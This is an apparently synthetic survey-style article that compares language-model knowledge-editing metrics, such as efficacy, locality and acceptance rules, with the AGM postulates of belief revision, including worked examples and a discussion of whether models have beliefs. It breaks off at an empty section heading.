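# Knowledge editing metrics and the AGM postulates of belief revision

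## What are knowledge editing and the AGM postulates?

Knowledge editing is a family of methods for changing a single fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. It is useful because some of the facts a model learns are wrong from the start, and others go out of date, as when a prime minister leaves office. Researchers judge an editing method by questioning the model before and after the change and counting the expected answers. Since the 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists have studied a related problem called belief revision, which is how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its core is a short list of postulates, which are formal conditions that every rational revision should meet. We can therefore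 ask which postulate each editing score gives evidence about, and whether any postulates are left untested.

### The editing task

Most papers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) uses the triple (Beyoncé, latest album, Cowboy Carter). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object o with a new one, o*, so (s, r, o) becomes (s, r, o*) in the notation of *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026).

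The researcher usually supplies less than a full triple, giving only a prompt, such as "Beyoncé's latest album is", and the answer that the model should give from now on. In an early example, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, took a model that named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia and edited it to answer "Windhoek". That edit corrected an error, but Hase and colleagues point out that almost all evaluations turn a true answer into a false one. The stock example in Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, changes Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. This is a strange way to practise repairing errors, but it doesn't undermine a comparison with AGM, because the postulates relate old beliefs, a new sentence and the resulting beliefs, whether or not the new sentence is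 true.

An editor is a method that takes a model and a new fact and returns a changed model. It either alters the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or leaves them alone and adds stored facts or extra components that are used when a relevant question arrives. This choice matters a great deal to engineers but much less for the comparison with AGM, because the four standard metrics measure only the model's answers. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, that the AGM postulates likewise let one treat a change of belief as a black box and specify its behaviour without specifying its implementation.

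The four metrics, in plain words:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new fact on the edit prompt.
- Paraphrase generalization is the share of reworded edit prompts on which the model gives the new fact.
- Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edit changes nothing.
- Portability is the share of questions about consequences of the new fact that the edited model answers correctly.

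Metric names vary across papers, which causes confusion. Efficacy is often called "reliability", and locality is often called "specificity". *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "generality" to cover both rewordings and questions whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, whereas Ren and colleagues call the first generalization and the second portability. De Cao and colleagues use "reliability" to include leaving the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged, which is now called locality, and "generality" to mean that the editor works on models that were not prepared for editing. Readers need to look at the prompts behind a score to know what it measures.

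### Where the comparison comes from

The link to belief revision grew out of what early researchers wanted an edit to change besides the one edited answer. De Cao and colleagues listed "consistency" among their aims, meaning that if the answer to a question changes, the answers to paraphrases of that question should change too. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) also wanted the model to change its answers to questions about facts that the edit logically entails. For example, an edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister should change the model's answers to rewordings of the edited question, but also to questions such as which country Johnson is prime minister of, or whether it is true or false that Theresa May is the UK prime minister.

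The Theresa May question is the more revealing of the two because it shows that an edit has consequences only in combination with what the model already accepts. "Johnson is the prime minister" does not by itself entail that May is not. The inference also needs the belief that the country has one prime minister at a time, which the model must retain from before the edit. A new belief may therefore conflict with an old one because of a general rule that the edit request doesn't mention. Mitchell and colleagues describe an edit's consequences in terms of its scope, the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects, rather than in logical terms. They concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous.

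Hase and colleagues made the connection between editing and belief revision explicit. They took the goal of earlier papers, including De Cao's and Mitchell's, to be models that stay logically consistent when they take in new information. They argued that editing shares the goals of belief revision and so "naturally inherits the challenges of belief revision". This reading fits Mitchell's paper well but is generous to De Cao's, where consistency covers only paraphrases.

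Knowledge editing inherits difficulties from belief revision. Suppose someone edits a model to accept that Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact does not settle which. Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems, some about what the right result of an edit would be, others about how to build benchmarks, and several about whether language models have beliefs that can be revised at all.

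Hase and colleagues prefer a Bayesian standard to AGM. In a Bayesian theory, beliefs come in degrees and new evidence shifts their probabilities, whereas in AGM an agent either accepts a sentence or does not. Hase and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on artificial data and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. They used the Bayesian model to calculate the exact probability each statement should have after an edit, and measured the language model against those probabilities. This is a richer standard for rational agents than AGM, but AGM is closer to the four metrics, because the usual versions of those metrics also ignore degrees of belief. They record whether the model's preferred answer is correct, or the same as before, but not the probability the model assigns to it.

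The AGM postulates are norms for rational belief revision. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, remarks that real cases of belief change may well violate them, and that this only makes those revisions irrational. Likewise, an editor that violates a postulate has a defect, provided that the postulate is a fair demand on that edit, but the violation does not refute AGM.

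### Belief sets, expansion and revision

AGM represents what an agent believes as a set of sentences in a formal language with the usual connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if and only if" (↔). For any set of sentences A, the consequence operator Cn gives Cn(A), the set of all logical consequences of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists three properties of Cn. A set's consequences include the set itself, adding premises never removes a consequence, and taking the consequences of the consequences yields nothing new. Cn(A) also includes everything that classical truth-functional logic can derive from A. Cn(∅), the set of consequences of no premises, is the set of tautologies.

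A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from it, written K = Cn(K). If an agent believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, its belief set also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" and endless other trivial consequences. No human or language model believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s prepared the ground for AGM, made this idealization easier to accept by interpreting K as the sentences an agent is committed to, which are many more than those it has in mind.

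Expansion is the simplest way to add a sentence p. It puts p into K, draws all the consequences and removes nothing:

K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

Expansion works well as long as p is consistent with K. If K contains ¬p, the result is useless because K+p contains both p and ¬p, and every sentence of the language follows from them. For any sentence r, p implies p ∨ r, and p ∨ r together with ¬p implies r. The whole language is the only inconsistent belief set, so every conflicting expansion produces the same set, regardless of K and p.

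Revision, K*p, adds p and removes other beliefs where consistency requires it. A conflicting edit introduces a fact that contradicts what the model already accepts, so it calls for both parts of revision. A compatible edit introduces a fact that contradicts nothing the model accepts, so expansion is enough.

Expansion has a definition, and so only one possible result. Revision does not. When p clashes with K there are typically several ways to make room for it, and logic alone does not pick one. That is why AGM describes revision through postulates, which fence off the acceptable operations and leave a choice among them. One standard way to build an acceptable operation passes through a third operation, contraction, written K÷p, which removes a sentence and adds nothing. The Levi identity puts the pieces together:

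K*p = (K÷¬p)+p

First give up ¬p, then add p by expansion. The order matters, since after the contraction nothing is left for p to contradict.

AGM has no explicit representation of time, so it does not formally distinguish an edit that corrects an old mistake from one that records a change in the world.

### The postulates

There are six basic postulates for revision.

| Postulate | Formula | In plain words |
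|---|---|---|
| Closure | K*p = Cn(K*p) | The revised set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K*p | The agent believes the new sentence afterwards. |
| Inclusion | K*p ⊆ K+p | Every belief after the revision follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K+p ⊆ K*p | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, every old belief stays and every joint consequence comes in. |
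| Consistency | If p is consistent, then K*p is consistent | A new sentence that could be true never leads to a contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q ∈ Cn(∅), then K*p = K*q | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revised set. |

Closure and extensionality are strong requirements, though they look like formalities. Closure requires an agent that accepts a sentence to accept its logical consequences too. Under extensionality, two differently worded sentences must lead to the same revision, but only if they are logically equivalent.

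Success is the most criticized postulate. Taken literally, it requires an agent given a contradiction to believe everything, and even when the input is consistent, it doesn't let the agent disbelieve the source. Logicians have developed families of "non-prioritized" operations that can reject new information. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, study one that distinguishes degrees of credibility. It accepts a fully credible sentence, gives up the negation of a half-credible sentence without accepting the sentence itself, and ignores a sentence that is not credible.

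Inclusion sets an upper bound on what an agent may come to believe, but it protects none of the old beliefs. An operation that discarded all of K and kept only Cn({p}) would always satisfy it. Almeida and Casals describe inclusion as preserving as much of the original set as possible, which their own formula does not support. Vacuity does protect old beliefs, by setting a lower bound, but only when ¬p is not in K. The same survey explains vacuity as the case in which the new belief is already in K and nothing changes. That case does follow, because if a consistent K contains p, then K+p = K, and inclusion and vacuity together give K*p = K. But the condition in the formula is much wider, since it also covers every p for which K contains neither p nor ¬p.

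When p contradicts K, K+p is the whole language, so any set of sentences satisfies inclusion. Vacuity does not apply, because it covers only cases where p is consistent with K. The other four postulates still require the result to be closed, contain p, be consistent if p is, and not depend on the wording of p.

A theorem shows that the operations that meet all six postulates are exactly the partial meet revisions. When p conflicts with K, a partial meet revision starts with the largest subsets of K that do not imply ¬p, meaning those that would imply ¬p if any other sentence of K were added. It selects the best of these subsets by some standard, keeps only the sentences that all the selected subsets share, and expands the result by p. The postulates do not fix the standard for selecting, so they allow a very wide range of revisions. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example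 a counterexample?*, call the six basic postulates "much too permissive" by themselves.

Two supplementary postulates constrain how revisions by different sentences relate to one another. Superexpansion, K*(p∧q) ⊆ (K*p)+q, means that revising by p∧q yields no beliefs beyond those from revising by p and then simply adding q. Subexpansion, if ¬q ∉ K*p then (K*p)+q ⊆ K*(p∧q), means that when q is consistent with K*p, revising by p∧q yields all of those beliefs.

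Superexpansion and subexpansion generalize inclusion and vacuity, as Camargo notes. If K is consistent and p is a tautology, then K*p = K and p∧q is equivalent to q. Superexpansion then becomes K*q ⊆ K+q, which is inclusion for q, and subexpansion becomes "if ¬q ∉ K, then K+q ⊆ K*q", which is vacuity for q. Some authors use other formulas for the last two postulates. Garapa and colleagues, for instance, use a pair about disjunctions. One of them says that if an agent would believe something after revising by p and also after revising by q, it should believe it after revising by p ∨ q. Given the six basic postulates, the two pairs are equivalent.

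Even together, the eight postulates are permissive enough to allow full meet revision, which keeps only the new sentence and its consequences when there is a conflict. They also place few constraints on series of revisions. The one notable constraint Pacuit and colleagues identify is that if q does not contradict K*p, revising by p and then by q gives nothing beyond revising by p∧q. If q does contradict K*p, the first revision does not constrain the second. Editors often have to make hundreds of changes to one model in sequence, and the original AGM theory is a weak guide to such sequences. It is most useful for comparison with single edits.

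### Shared names and two forms of vacuity

Contraction has postulates of its own, and three of them share a name with a revision postulate while stating something else.

| Name | For revision (adding p) | For contraction (removing p) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K*p | If p is not a tautology, then p ∉ K÷p |
| Inclusion | K*p ⊆ K+p | K÷p ⊆ K |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K+p ⊆ K*p | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K |

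The most serious mix-up is over inclusion. Applying the contraction formula to an ordinary edit would forbid the edited model from holding any new belief, so every successful edit would count as a violation. The contraction column is the right one, however, for methods that delete a fact without replacing it.

Vacuity for revision also comes in two forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as an equality, K*p = K+p whenever ¬p ∉ K. Garapa and colleagues, Pacuit and colleagues, and Almeida and Casals all state it as the single inclusion K+p ⊆ K*p. The inclusion postulate supplies the other half of the equality, so the two full lists of postulates are equivalent, but they differ in which postulates a faulty editor violates. Suppose a compatible edit adds a belief that does not follow from the old beliefs and the new fact together, and does no other damage. Under the equality,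 the editor violates both inclusion and vacuity. Under the single inclusion, it violates only inclusion, and an editor violates vacuity only when it loses a belief that should have stayed or fails to add one that it should have. Because the single inclusion separates these two kinds of fault, vacuity means that form from here on.

### An example: where Mira works

A small invented case makes the definitions concrete. Let K be the belief set that follows from these five sentences:

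- Mira works in Lyon.
- Lyon is in France.
- Turin is in Italy.
- A person works in one city (that is, nobody works in two).
- Osman works in Porto.

Lyon, Turin and Porto are different cities, and "works in Italy" means "works in a city in Italy". The edit replaces (Mira, works in, Lyon) with (Mira, works in, Turin), so the new sentence p is "Mira works in Turin".

K contains ¬p, because it follows from "Mira works in Lyon" and "nobody works in two cities" that Mira does not work in Turin. The edit is therefore a conflicting one, and K+p contains both p and ¬p. By the argument above, K+p then contains every sentence in the language, including "Lyon is in Italy", "Osman works in Porto" and "Osman does not work in Porto".

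Now remove the first sentence. Let K′ be the belief set that follows from the other four, so that K′ contains nothing about where Mira works. The sentence p contradicts nothing in K′, which makes the same edit a compatible one, and expansion gives a usable result:

K′+p = Cn({Lyon is in France, Turin is in Italy, a person works in one city, Osman works in Porto, Mira works in Turin})

All five sentences could be true together, so the set is consistent. It still contains everything in K′, including the belief that Osman works in Porto. It also contains new beliefs that follow only from p combined with an old belief. Mira works in Italy, because Turin is there. She does not work in Lyon, because nobody works in two cities. She and Osman do not work in the same city. Inclusion and vacuity together require K′*p to equal K′+p, so AGM fully determines the result of this edit.

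K′+p does not contain the plausible sentence "Mira does not work in France". She works only in Turin, which is in Italy, but K′ does not rule out a city lying in two countries. If it did, the sentence would follow. The conflict in K also depends on a background belief, the one-city rule. Without it, Mira could work in both Lyon and Turin, and p would contradict nothing in K. Pacuit and colleagues similarly observe that alleged counterexamples to belief revision theory often depend on assumptions missing from the formal description. Anyone who tests an editor against a postulate faces the same risk, so they first have to establish what the model believed before the edit.

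In the conflicting version, the postulates prescribe much less. K*p has to contain p and be consistent, so it cannot keep both "Mira works in Lyon" and the one-city rule. Most people would give up the belief that she works in Lyon. Theories of epistemic entrenchment, which rank beliefs by how reluctant an agent should be to give them up, support that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their guiding idea as favouring general laws over single facts because laws explain more. The basic postulates do not favour either choice, so an agent who dropped the rule and concluded that Mira works in two cities would also satisfy them.

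Removing only "Mira works in Lyon" is not enough. Because K is closed, it also contains "Mira works in Lyon or Osman works in Turin", which follows from the first half. Suppose a revision keeps this disjunction and the one-city rule. Since Mira no longer works in Lyon, Osman must work in Turin, which contradicts the belief that he works in Porto. The revision must therefore also remove either the disjunction or the belief about Porto. A sensible reviser would give up the disjunction, since the only reason to believe it was the belief about Lyon, but the AGM postulates do not require this. In this conflict inclusion excludes nothing and vacuity does not apply, so an agent could stop believing that Osman works in Porto upon learning that Mira works in Turin without violating any AGM postulate.

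## How can scores on prompts stand for claims about a belief set?

In the example of Mira, five sentences generated all of K, so we could check what each postulate required. Nobody can write down such a list for a language model. A researcher can only give the model prompts before and after the edit and see the probabilities it assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word). To use a score as evidence about a postulate, we need a rule for deciding from those probabilities which sentences the model accepts. Researchers use several such rules, and switching between them can reverse the ranking of editing methods.

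### The formulas

Two benchmarks supply most of the formulas. ZsRE is a set of factual questions with answers, and CounterFact is a set of edits that each replace a true fact with a false one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, state the metrics for both. Edit i has an edit prompt xᵢ, an old object oᵢ, a new object oᵢ*, a reworded prompt xᵢ′, and an unrelated prompt zᵢ with a listed answer aᵢ. P′(o ∣ x) is the probability that the edited model gives to the answer o after the prompt x. Each score is the share of edits that meet a condition:

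| Metric | Condition on ZsRE | Condition on CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | oᵢ* = argmaxₒ P′(o ∣ xᵢ) | P′(oᵢ* ∣ xᵢ) > P′(oᵢ ∣ xᵢ) |
| Paraphrase generalization | oᵢ* = argmaxₒ P′(o ∣ xᵢ′) | P′(oᵢ* ∣ xᵢ′) > P′(oᵢ ∣ xᵢ′) |
| Locality | aᵢ = argmaxₒ P′(o ∣ zᵢ) | P′(oᵢ* ∣ zᵢ) < P′(oᵢ ∣ zᵢ) |

"Argmax" picks the most probable answer, so on ZsRE the new object has to be more probable than every other answer. On CounterFact it only has to be more probable than the old object. CounterFact's unrelated prompts have the old object as their right answer. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) reproduces an edit that changes Leonardo Balada's place of work from Pittsburgh to Paris. One unrelated prompt for this edit is "Carlo Rovelli was employed in", and the edited model passes if it still assigns Pittsburgh a higher probability than Paris.

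*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) uses a second definition of locality, which compares the edited model's output with the original model's output instead of with a listed answer. Only this definition measures change. In the results of Liu and colleagues, an unedited Llama 3 model scores 32% for locality on ZsRE because it gets most of the unrelated questions wrong. Under the definition in *HoReN*, it would automatically score 100%.

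Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, score portability on the text that the model generates in reply to each question.

Many papers then merge the metrics into one number. Liu and colleagues use the harmonic mean of efficacy (E), paraphrase generalization (G) and locality (L):

Score = 3 / (1/E + 1/G + 1/L)

Kwon and colleagues take a harmonic mean of five scores, adding portability and a measure of fluency. Fang and colleagues take the geometric mean of three, (E × G × L)^(1/3).

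### From prompts to sets of sentences

To translate prompts into beliefs, we need to choose a probe set Q and an acceptance rule. Q is a finite list of sentences on which to test the model, each made by joining a prompt to a possible answer. For example, "Mira works in" and "Turin" make "Mira works in Turin". The acceptance rule determines when the model's output on a prompt counts as believing the sentence. Let B be the sentences in Q that the model accepts before the edit, and B′ those it accepts after. If the model has a belief set K and the rule detects its beliefs correctly, then B = K ∩ Q. If the editor also performed a revision by p, then B′ = (K*p) ∩ Q.

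B and B′ are finite samples, so they cannot be belief sets themselves. Closure can therefore require B′ to contain only those of its consequences that are in Q. This requirement follows because B′ is the part of K*p that lies within Q, and K*p is closed, so it contains everything that follows from B′. If p is in Q, success becomes p ∈ B′.

Sampling makes vacuity easier to refute than inclusion. In the compatible version of the Mira edit, the model starts with no view about where she works. Suppose B contains "Turin is in Italy" and Q contains "Mira works in Italy", which the model does not accept after the edit. This violates vacuity whatever else the model believes. Since B is part of K, K+p contains everything that follows from B and p, and vacuity requires K*p to contain all of K+p.

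Now suppose that Q leaves out "Turin is in Italy" and the edited model does accept "Mira works in Italy". That belief does not follow from B and p, but it may follow from K and p, since K may already contain "Turin is in Italy". To show a violation of inclusion, the tester has to rule out support from untested beliefs.

The tester also has to measure B, because a dataset's labels are an unreliable guide to it. Liu and colleagues describe the old object in CounterFact as the model's own answer before the edit, but their three unedited models give the new object a higher probability than the old one on 7%, 13% and 15% of edits. In those cases the edit may not conflict with anything the model accepted, and the model may even have accepted the new fact already.

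### Three acceptance rules

A model accepts a sentence under the top-token rule if each token of the answer is the most probable next token. Under likelihood comparison, it accepts the sentence if the answer is more probable than a specified alternative. Under string match, it accepts the sentence if the answer appears anywhere in the text it generates.

Different scoring rules can disagree about whether a model accepts a claim. Suppose that after an edit, a model continues "Mira works in" with "a" at probability 0.40, "Turin" at 0.20 and "Lyon" at 0.05. The model does not accept that Mira works in Turin under the top-token rule, because "a" is more probable than "Turin", but it does under likelihood comparison with "Lyon". String match would count "a laboratory in Turin" as acceptance, but also "a laboratory, having failed to find a job in Turin", which implies that she works elsewhere.

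Pohl and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They compared four editors:

- MEMIT, which calculates changes to the weights of a few layers
- LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights
- an in-context editor, which places the new facts in front of every prompt
- a retriever, which places only the four most relevant facts there

They drew 2,048 random examples from each of four benchmarks and applied the edits in batches of 16 to two models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT2-XL (1.5 billion). Only CounterFact consistently lists the rival answers needed for all three rules. These are its results on GPT-J:

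| Editor | Likelihood comparison | Top token | String match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.866 | 0.312 | 0.462 |
| Retriever | 0.800 | 0.365 | 0.505 |
| In-context | 0.794 | 0.391 | 0.511 |
| LoRA | 0.688 | 0.356 | 0.442 |
| No edit | 0.614 | 0.095 | 0.200 |

Of the four editors, MEMIT ranks first under likelihood comparison, the rule its inventors used on CounterFact, and last under the top-token rule. The same reversal occurs on GPT2-XL, where MEMIT scores 0.779 under likelihood comparison and 0.205 under the top-token rule. Pohl and colleagues write that MEMIT is also the worst under string match, but LoRA scores lower in their figures on both models.

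Both models are small and old, but the gap between the rules also appears in OLMo-2, a newer model with 7 billion parameters. Kwon and colleagues made 2,000 edits to it with MEMIT and scored the result both ways. Efficacy was 0.961 by likelihood comparison and 0.830 by top token. On reworded prompts, the scores were 0.831 and 0.443, so the edited model often ranked the new object above the old one without giving it as the answer.

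Likelihood comparison can also give a ruined model scores of around 50%. Liu and colleagues ran MEMIT on Llama 3 through all 20,877 edits in CounterFact, one at a time. The final model scored 50.95% for efficacy, 50.95% for paraphrase generalization and 49.05% for locality. Efficacy and locality add up to exactly 100%, as we would expect if the model preferred one object to the other regardless of the prompt's subject. After a similar run on ZsRE, which scores the model's top answer instead of comparing likelihoods, all three scores were below 1%.

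The likelihood rule has two versions. Pohl and colleagues compare the probabilities of whole answers, whereas Kwon and colleagues average the log-probability per token to avoid penalizing long answers. Suppose the new object has two tokens with probability 0.5 each and the old object has one token with probability 0.3. The new object's total probability is 0.25, which is lower than the old object's, but its per-token average corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which is higher.

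String match accepts too much, which is the opposite of the top-token rule's weakness. Pohl and colleagues had people judge the answers generated for 200 prompts. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and later added that he was born in Rome, and string match counted the second remark as a success. Such false positives became more common once the text ran past about 30 tokens. At 24 tokens, string match agreed with the human judges on 88% to 92% of answers, depending on the benchmark, although three quarters of the prompts came from a group chosen because a match appeared late in the text.

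The top-token rule and likelihood comparison almost never count a model as having no opinion, because some answer is always the most probable and one of two rivals nearly always scores higher than the other. If the rivals are Lyon and Turin, a model that has never encountered Mira still counts as believing that she works in one of them. AGM relies on the distinction between believing ¬p and having no opinion about p, because vacuity applies only to an agent that does not already believe ¬p.

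Pohl and colleagues think string match may have the most intrinsic validity, since people use these models to generate text. That seems right for short outputs, and the top-token rule is a reasonable, stricter alternative. Likelihood comparison is too weak to stand for belief, because a model can assign Turin a higher probability than Lyon and still answer "Paris". It does detect that an edit has moved the model towards the new fact, which is useful when developing an editor.

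### Averages and universal claims

A postulate covers every sentence and every revision, so an editor violates it by failing even once. Metrics, however, are averages over a sample. If each edit either passes or fails, an efficacy of 0.96 means that the editor violated the success postulate on 4 of every 100 edits tested. A score of 1.00 would only mean that no violation turned up in the sample. It is still sensible, for engineering reasons, to prefer an editor with fewer violations, but the AGM postulates do not provide a way to grade operations by how often they fail.

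Partial credit makes it even harder to treat a score as a claim about a belief set. Kwon et al. and Fang et al. both average over tokens when they score efficacy, so a model that gets three tokens of a four-token answer right earns 0.75 for that edit. But a belief set either contains a sentence or does not, and an answer with one wrong token may name a different person.

Averaging can also hide a failure on one metric behind high scores on others. Fang and colleagues tested GRACE, an editor that keeps its edits in a lookup table outside the model's weights. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3, it scored 0.99 for efficacy, 0.02 for paraphrase generalization and 1.00 for locality, so it almost never gave the new fact when the wording changed. The arithmetic mean of these scores is still 0.67, while the geometric mean is 0.27 and the harmonic mean is 0.06. Kwon and colleagues chose the harmonic mean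 because one very low score pulls it down sharply.

Choosing a different mean doesn't help when the trade-off happens inside a single score. The RippleEdits benchmark mixes questions about the consequences of an edit with questions whose answers should stay the same. When Pohl and colleagues ran it with string match, the unedited GPT-J scored 0.543, higher than all four editors, at least in part because an unedited model gets the questions about unchanged facts right by design.

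Separate averages also don't show whether the same edits pass each test. Suppose each edit gets one pass-or-fail test per metric. If efficacy and locality are both 0.9, the share of edits that pass both tests could be anything from 0.8 to 0.9. If all four metrics are 0.9, the share that pass all four tests could be as low as 0.6. The AGM postulates apply jointly to each revision, so this last share corresponds to them more closely than any mean of the four scores does. Researchers can easily compute it from data they already collect.

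### The lottery problem

All three acceptance rules depend on a prompt with a gap at the end, which makes it awkward to test sentences with "not", "and" or "or". Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a measure that works for any sentence. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p). The model's credence in p, meaning how strongly it believes p, is then

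cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the sum excludes replies that neither assent nor dissent, such as a refusal to discuss the matter. The obvious way to turn credence into acceptance is to choose a threshold and say that the model accepts any claim whose credence exceeds it.

Thresholds conflict with closure, a problem philosophers call the lottery paradox. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 0.99, so an agent with accurate credences accepts that ticket 1 will lose. It accepts the same about every other ticket. Closure then requires it to accept that all 100 tickets will lose, which has probability 0. Since it also accepts that one ticket will win, its accepted sentences are inconsistent, even though its credences are all accurate.

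Raising the threshold does not solve this. A threshold t fails for any lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets, so a threshold of 0.999 fails for a lottery with 1,001 tickets. A threshold of exactly 1 would work in principle, because a conjunction of certain sentences is also certain. But a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so its credence in a sentence never reaches 1.

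The same problem arises on a smaller scale with ordinary facts. Two independent facts with credence 0.96 both pass a threshold of 0.95, but their conjunction has probability 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.92, and fails. With twenty such facts, the conjunction's probability falls to about 0.44, so the agent should think it more likely than not that at least one is false.

Here the acceptance rule is at fault, and a tester who overlooked this would blame the editor. If each of n premises has a credence of at least t, then each is false with probability at most 1 − t, and the probability that any of them is false is at most n(1 − t). Whatever follows from the premises together must therefore have a probability of at least 1 − n(1 − t), which is 0.90 for two premises at 0.95. A model that gives 0.95 to both "Mira works in Turin" and "Turin is in Italy" may coherently give 0.90 to "Mira works in Italy",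 even though that is below the threshold. Giving it 0.60 would be incoherent. A fair test of closure should therefore use few premises, all of which the model holds with high credence.

A model's credence is hard to measure. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80% confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by being almost certain to write the answer followed by "I am 80% sure of it". An acceptance rule based only on the probability of the answer's tokens would treat the second model as nearly certain. Nobody knows which way a given model expresses confidence, and fine-tuning may shift it from one to the other.

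### Do language models have beliefs to revise?

So far we have assumed that the sample B is drawn from a belief set K, but Hase and colleagues describe two views on which there is no such set. On the first, a language model simulates agents. It learned from text by millions of authors who disagree, and it represents an author's beliefs to predict that author's words. They quote Jacob Andreas, who holds that "beliefs exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". An edit request usually comes without context, so it is unclear whose beliefs it should change. On the second view, a model is more like a database. A database has no aim of its own to be truthful or consistent, and if two of its entries contradict each other, the people who built it are responsible.

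Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Imagining also represents the world, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false, while a false belief is defective just because it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text serve to predict text, so a false representation that helps with prediction is not defective. Such a model therefore has no beliefs in general. Nor should we expect it to be coherent, since the text it predicts is full of contradictions. It is arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs.

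Developers often fine-tune a model on human ratings that reward truthful answers, among other things. Hofweber and colleagues reply that this training can give the model's internal states the new function of being true, and that states with this function can be beliefs. Because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, norms of logical coherence then apply to the model. They think the same may hold for models that receive camera images or are trained on text selected for its truth.

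The argument is weakest in its step from ratings to truth. Raters reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and Hase and colleagues add that nobody knows how far current fine-tuning moves a model from imitating its sources towards having views of its own. The argument also creates a problem for research on editing, because GPT-J and GPT2-XL, the two models in the comparison of acceptance rules, were not fine-tuned for truthfulness. If the argument is right, coherence norms do not apply to them, and their failures are little evidence of how well an editor revises beliefs.

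Recent experiments do not settle the dispute. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked models for their probabilities before and after new evidence. The updated probabilities differed by up to 30% on average from the correct update of the model's own initial probabilities. On a betting market, models often did not bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. Strong models showed these faults too. A defender of the database view would expect these results, but so would someone who thinks models have beliefs and manage them badly, as people often do.

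Much of the translation still works even if models have no beliefs, because B and B′ record which sentences a model's outputs support under a stated rule, and we can compare them either way. The postulates then specify how a product should behave. A user who is told both that Mira works in Turin and that she works in France has reason to complain, whether or not the system has beliefs. If models are simulators, the tester also has to fix the context, for instance by using the same instructions and persona before and after the edit. A new fact that appears under one persona but not another would then be a limit on the edit's reach rather than a contradiction.

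Without a belief set, we could no longer call a violation irrational or appeal to beliefs outside Q. Those outside beliefs matter most for inclusion, where a new answer that looks like a violation may be allowed because an unprobed belief supports it. The tester would have to state in advance which background sentences count.

On either view, testers need to account for the incoherence of unedited models. If K is inconsistent, it contains ¬p for every p, so every edit counts as conflicting and vacuity never applies. Testers can avoid this by choosing a probe set on which the unedited model is consistent. They should also check what the model could do before the edit. Hase and colleagues note that when an edit fails to spread to related facts, the cause may be the editor, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its tendency to reproduce its training text. Suppose an unedited model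 accepts that Osman works in Porto and that Porto is in Portugal, but cannot say in which country Osman works. Its failure on the same question about Mira after the edit would then be weak evidence against the editor.

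## Does efficacy test the success postulate?

Efficacy and success are the closest pairing of a metric with a postulate. Success requires p ∈ K*p, where p is the edit prompt completed with the new object. A tester who finds p among the sentences the model accepts after the edit has therefore checked the postulate for that edit. The tester doesn't need to measure what the model believed beforehand or ask which background beliefs might support p.

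Efficacy and success also share the same limitations. An editor that made the model accept every sentence in the language would always satisfy success, and an editor that did nothing would satisfy it for any fact the model already accepted. Doing nothing is the right response to such facts, but it doesn't show that the editor can bring a model to accept anything. A tester can exclude these cases by counting only edits whose new fact the unedited model does not accept.

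Efficacy also matches the success postulate only if its scoring rule detects acceptance, and comparing likelihoods often fails to do this. If an edited model continues "Mira works in" with "Paris" at probability 0.70, "Turin" at 0.03 and "Lyon" at 0.02, the edit counts towards efficacy because "Turin" is more likely than "Lyon", although the model accepts neither. Accepting Paris even commits it to ¬p under the one-city rule.

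### Can the model write the answer unaided?

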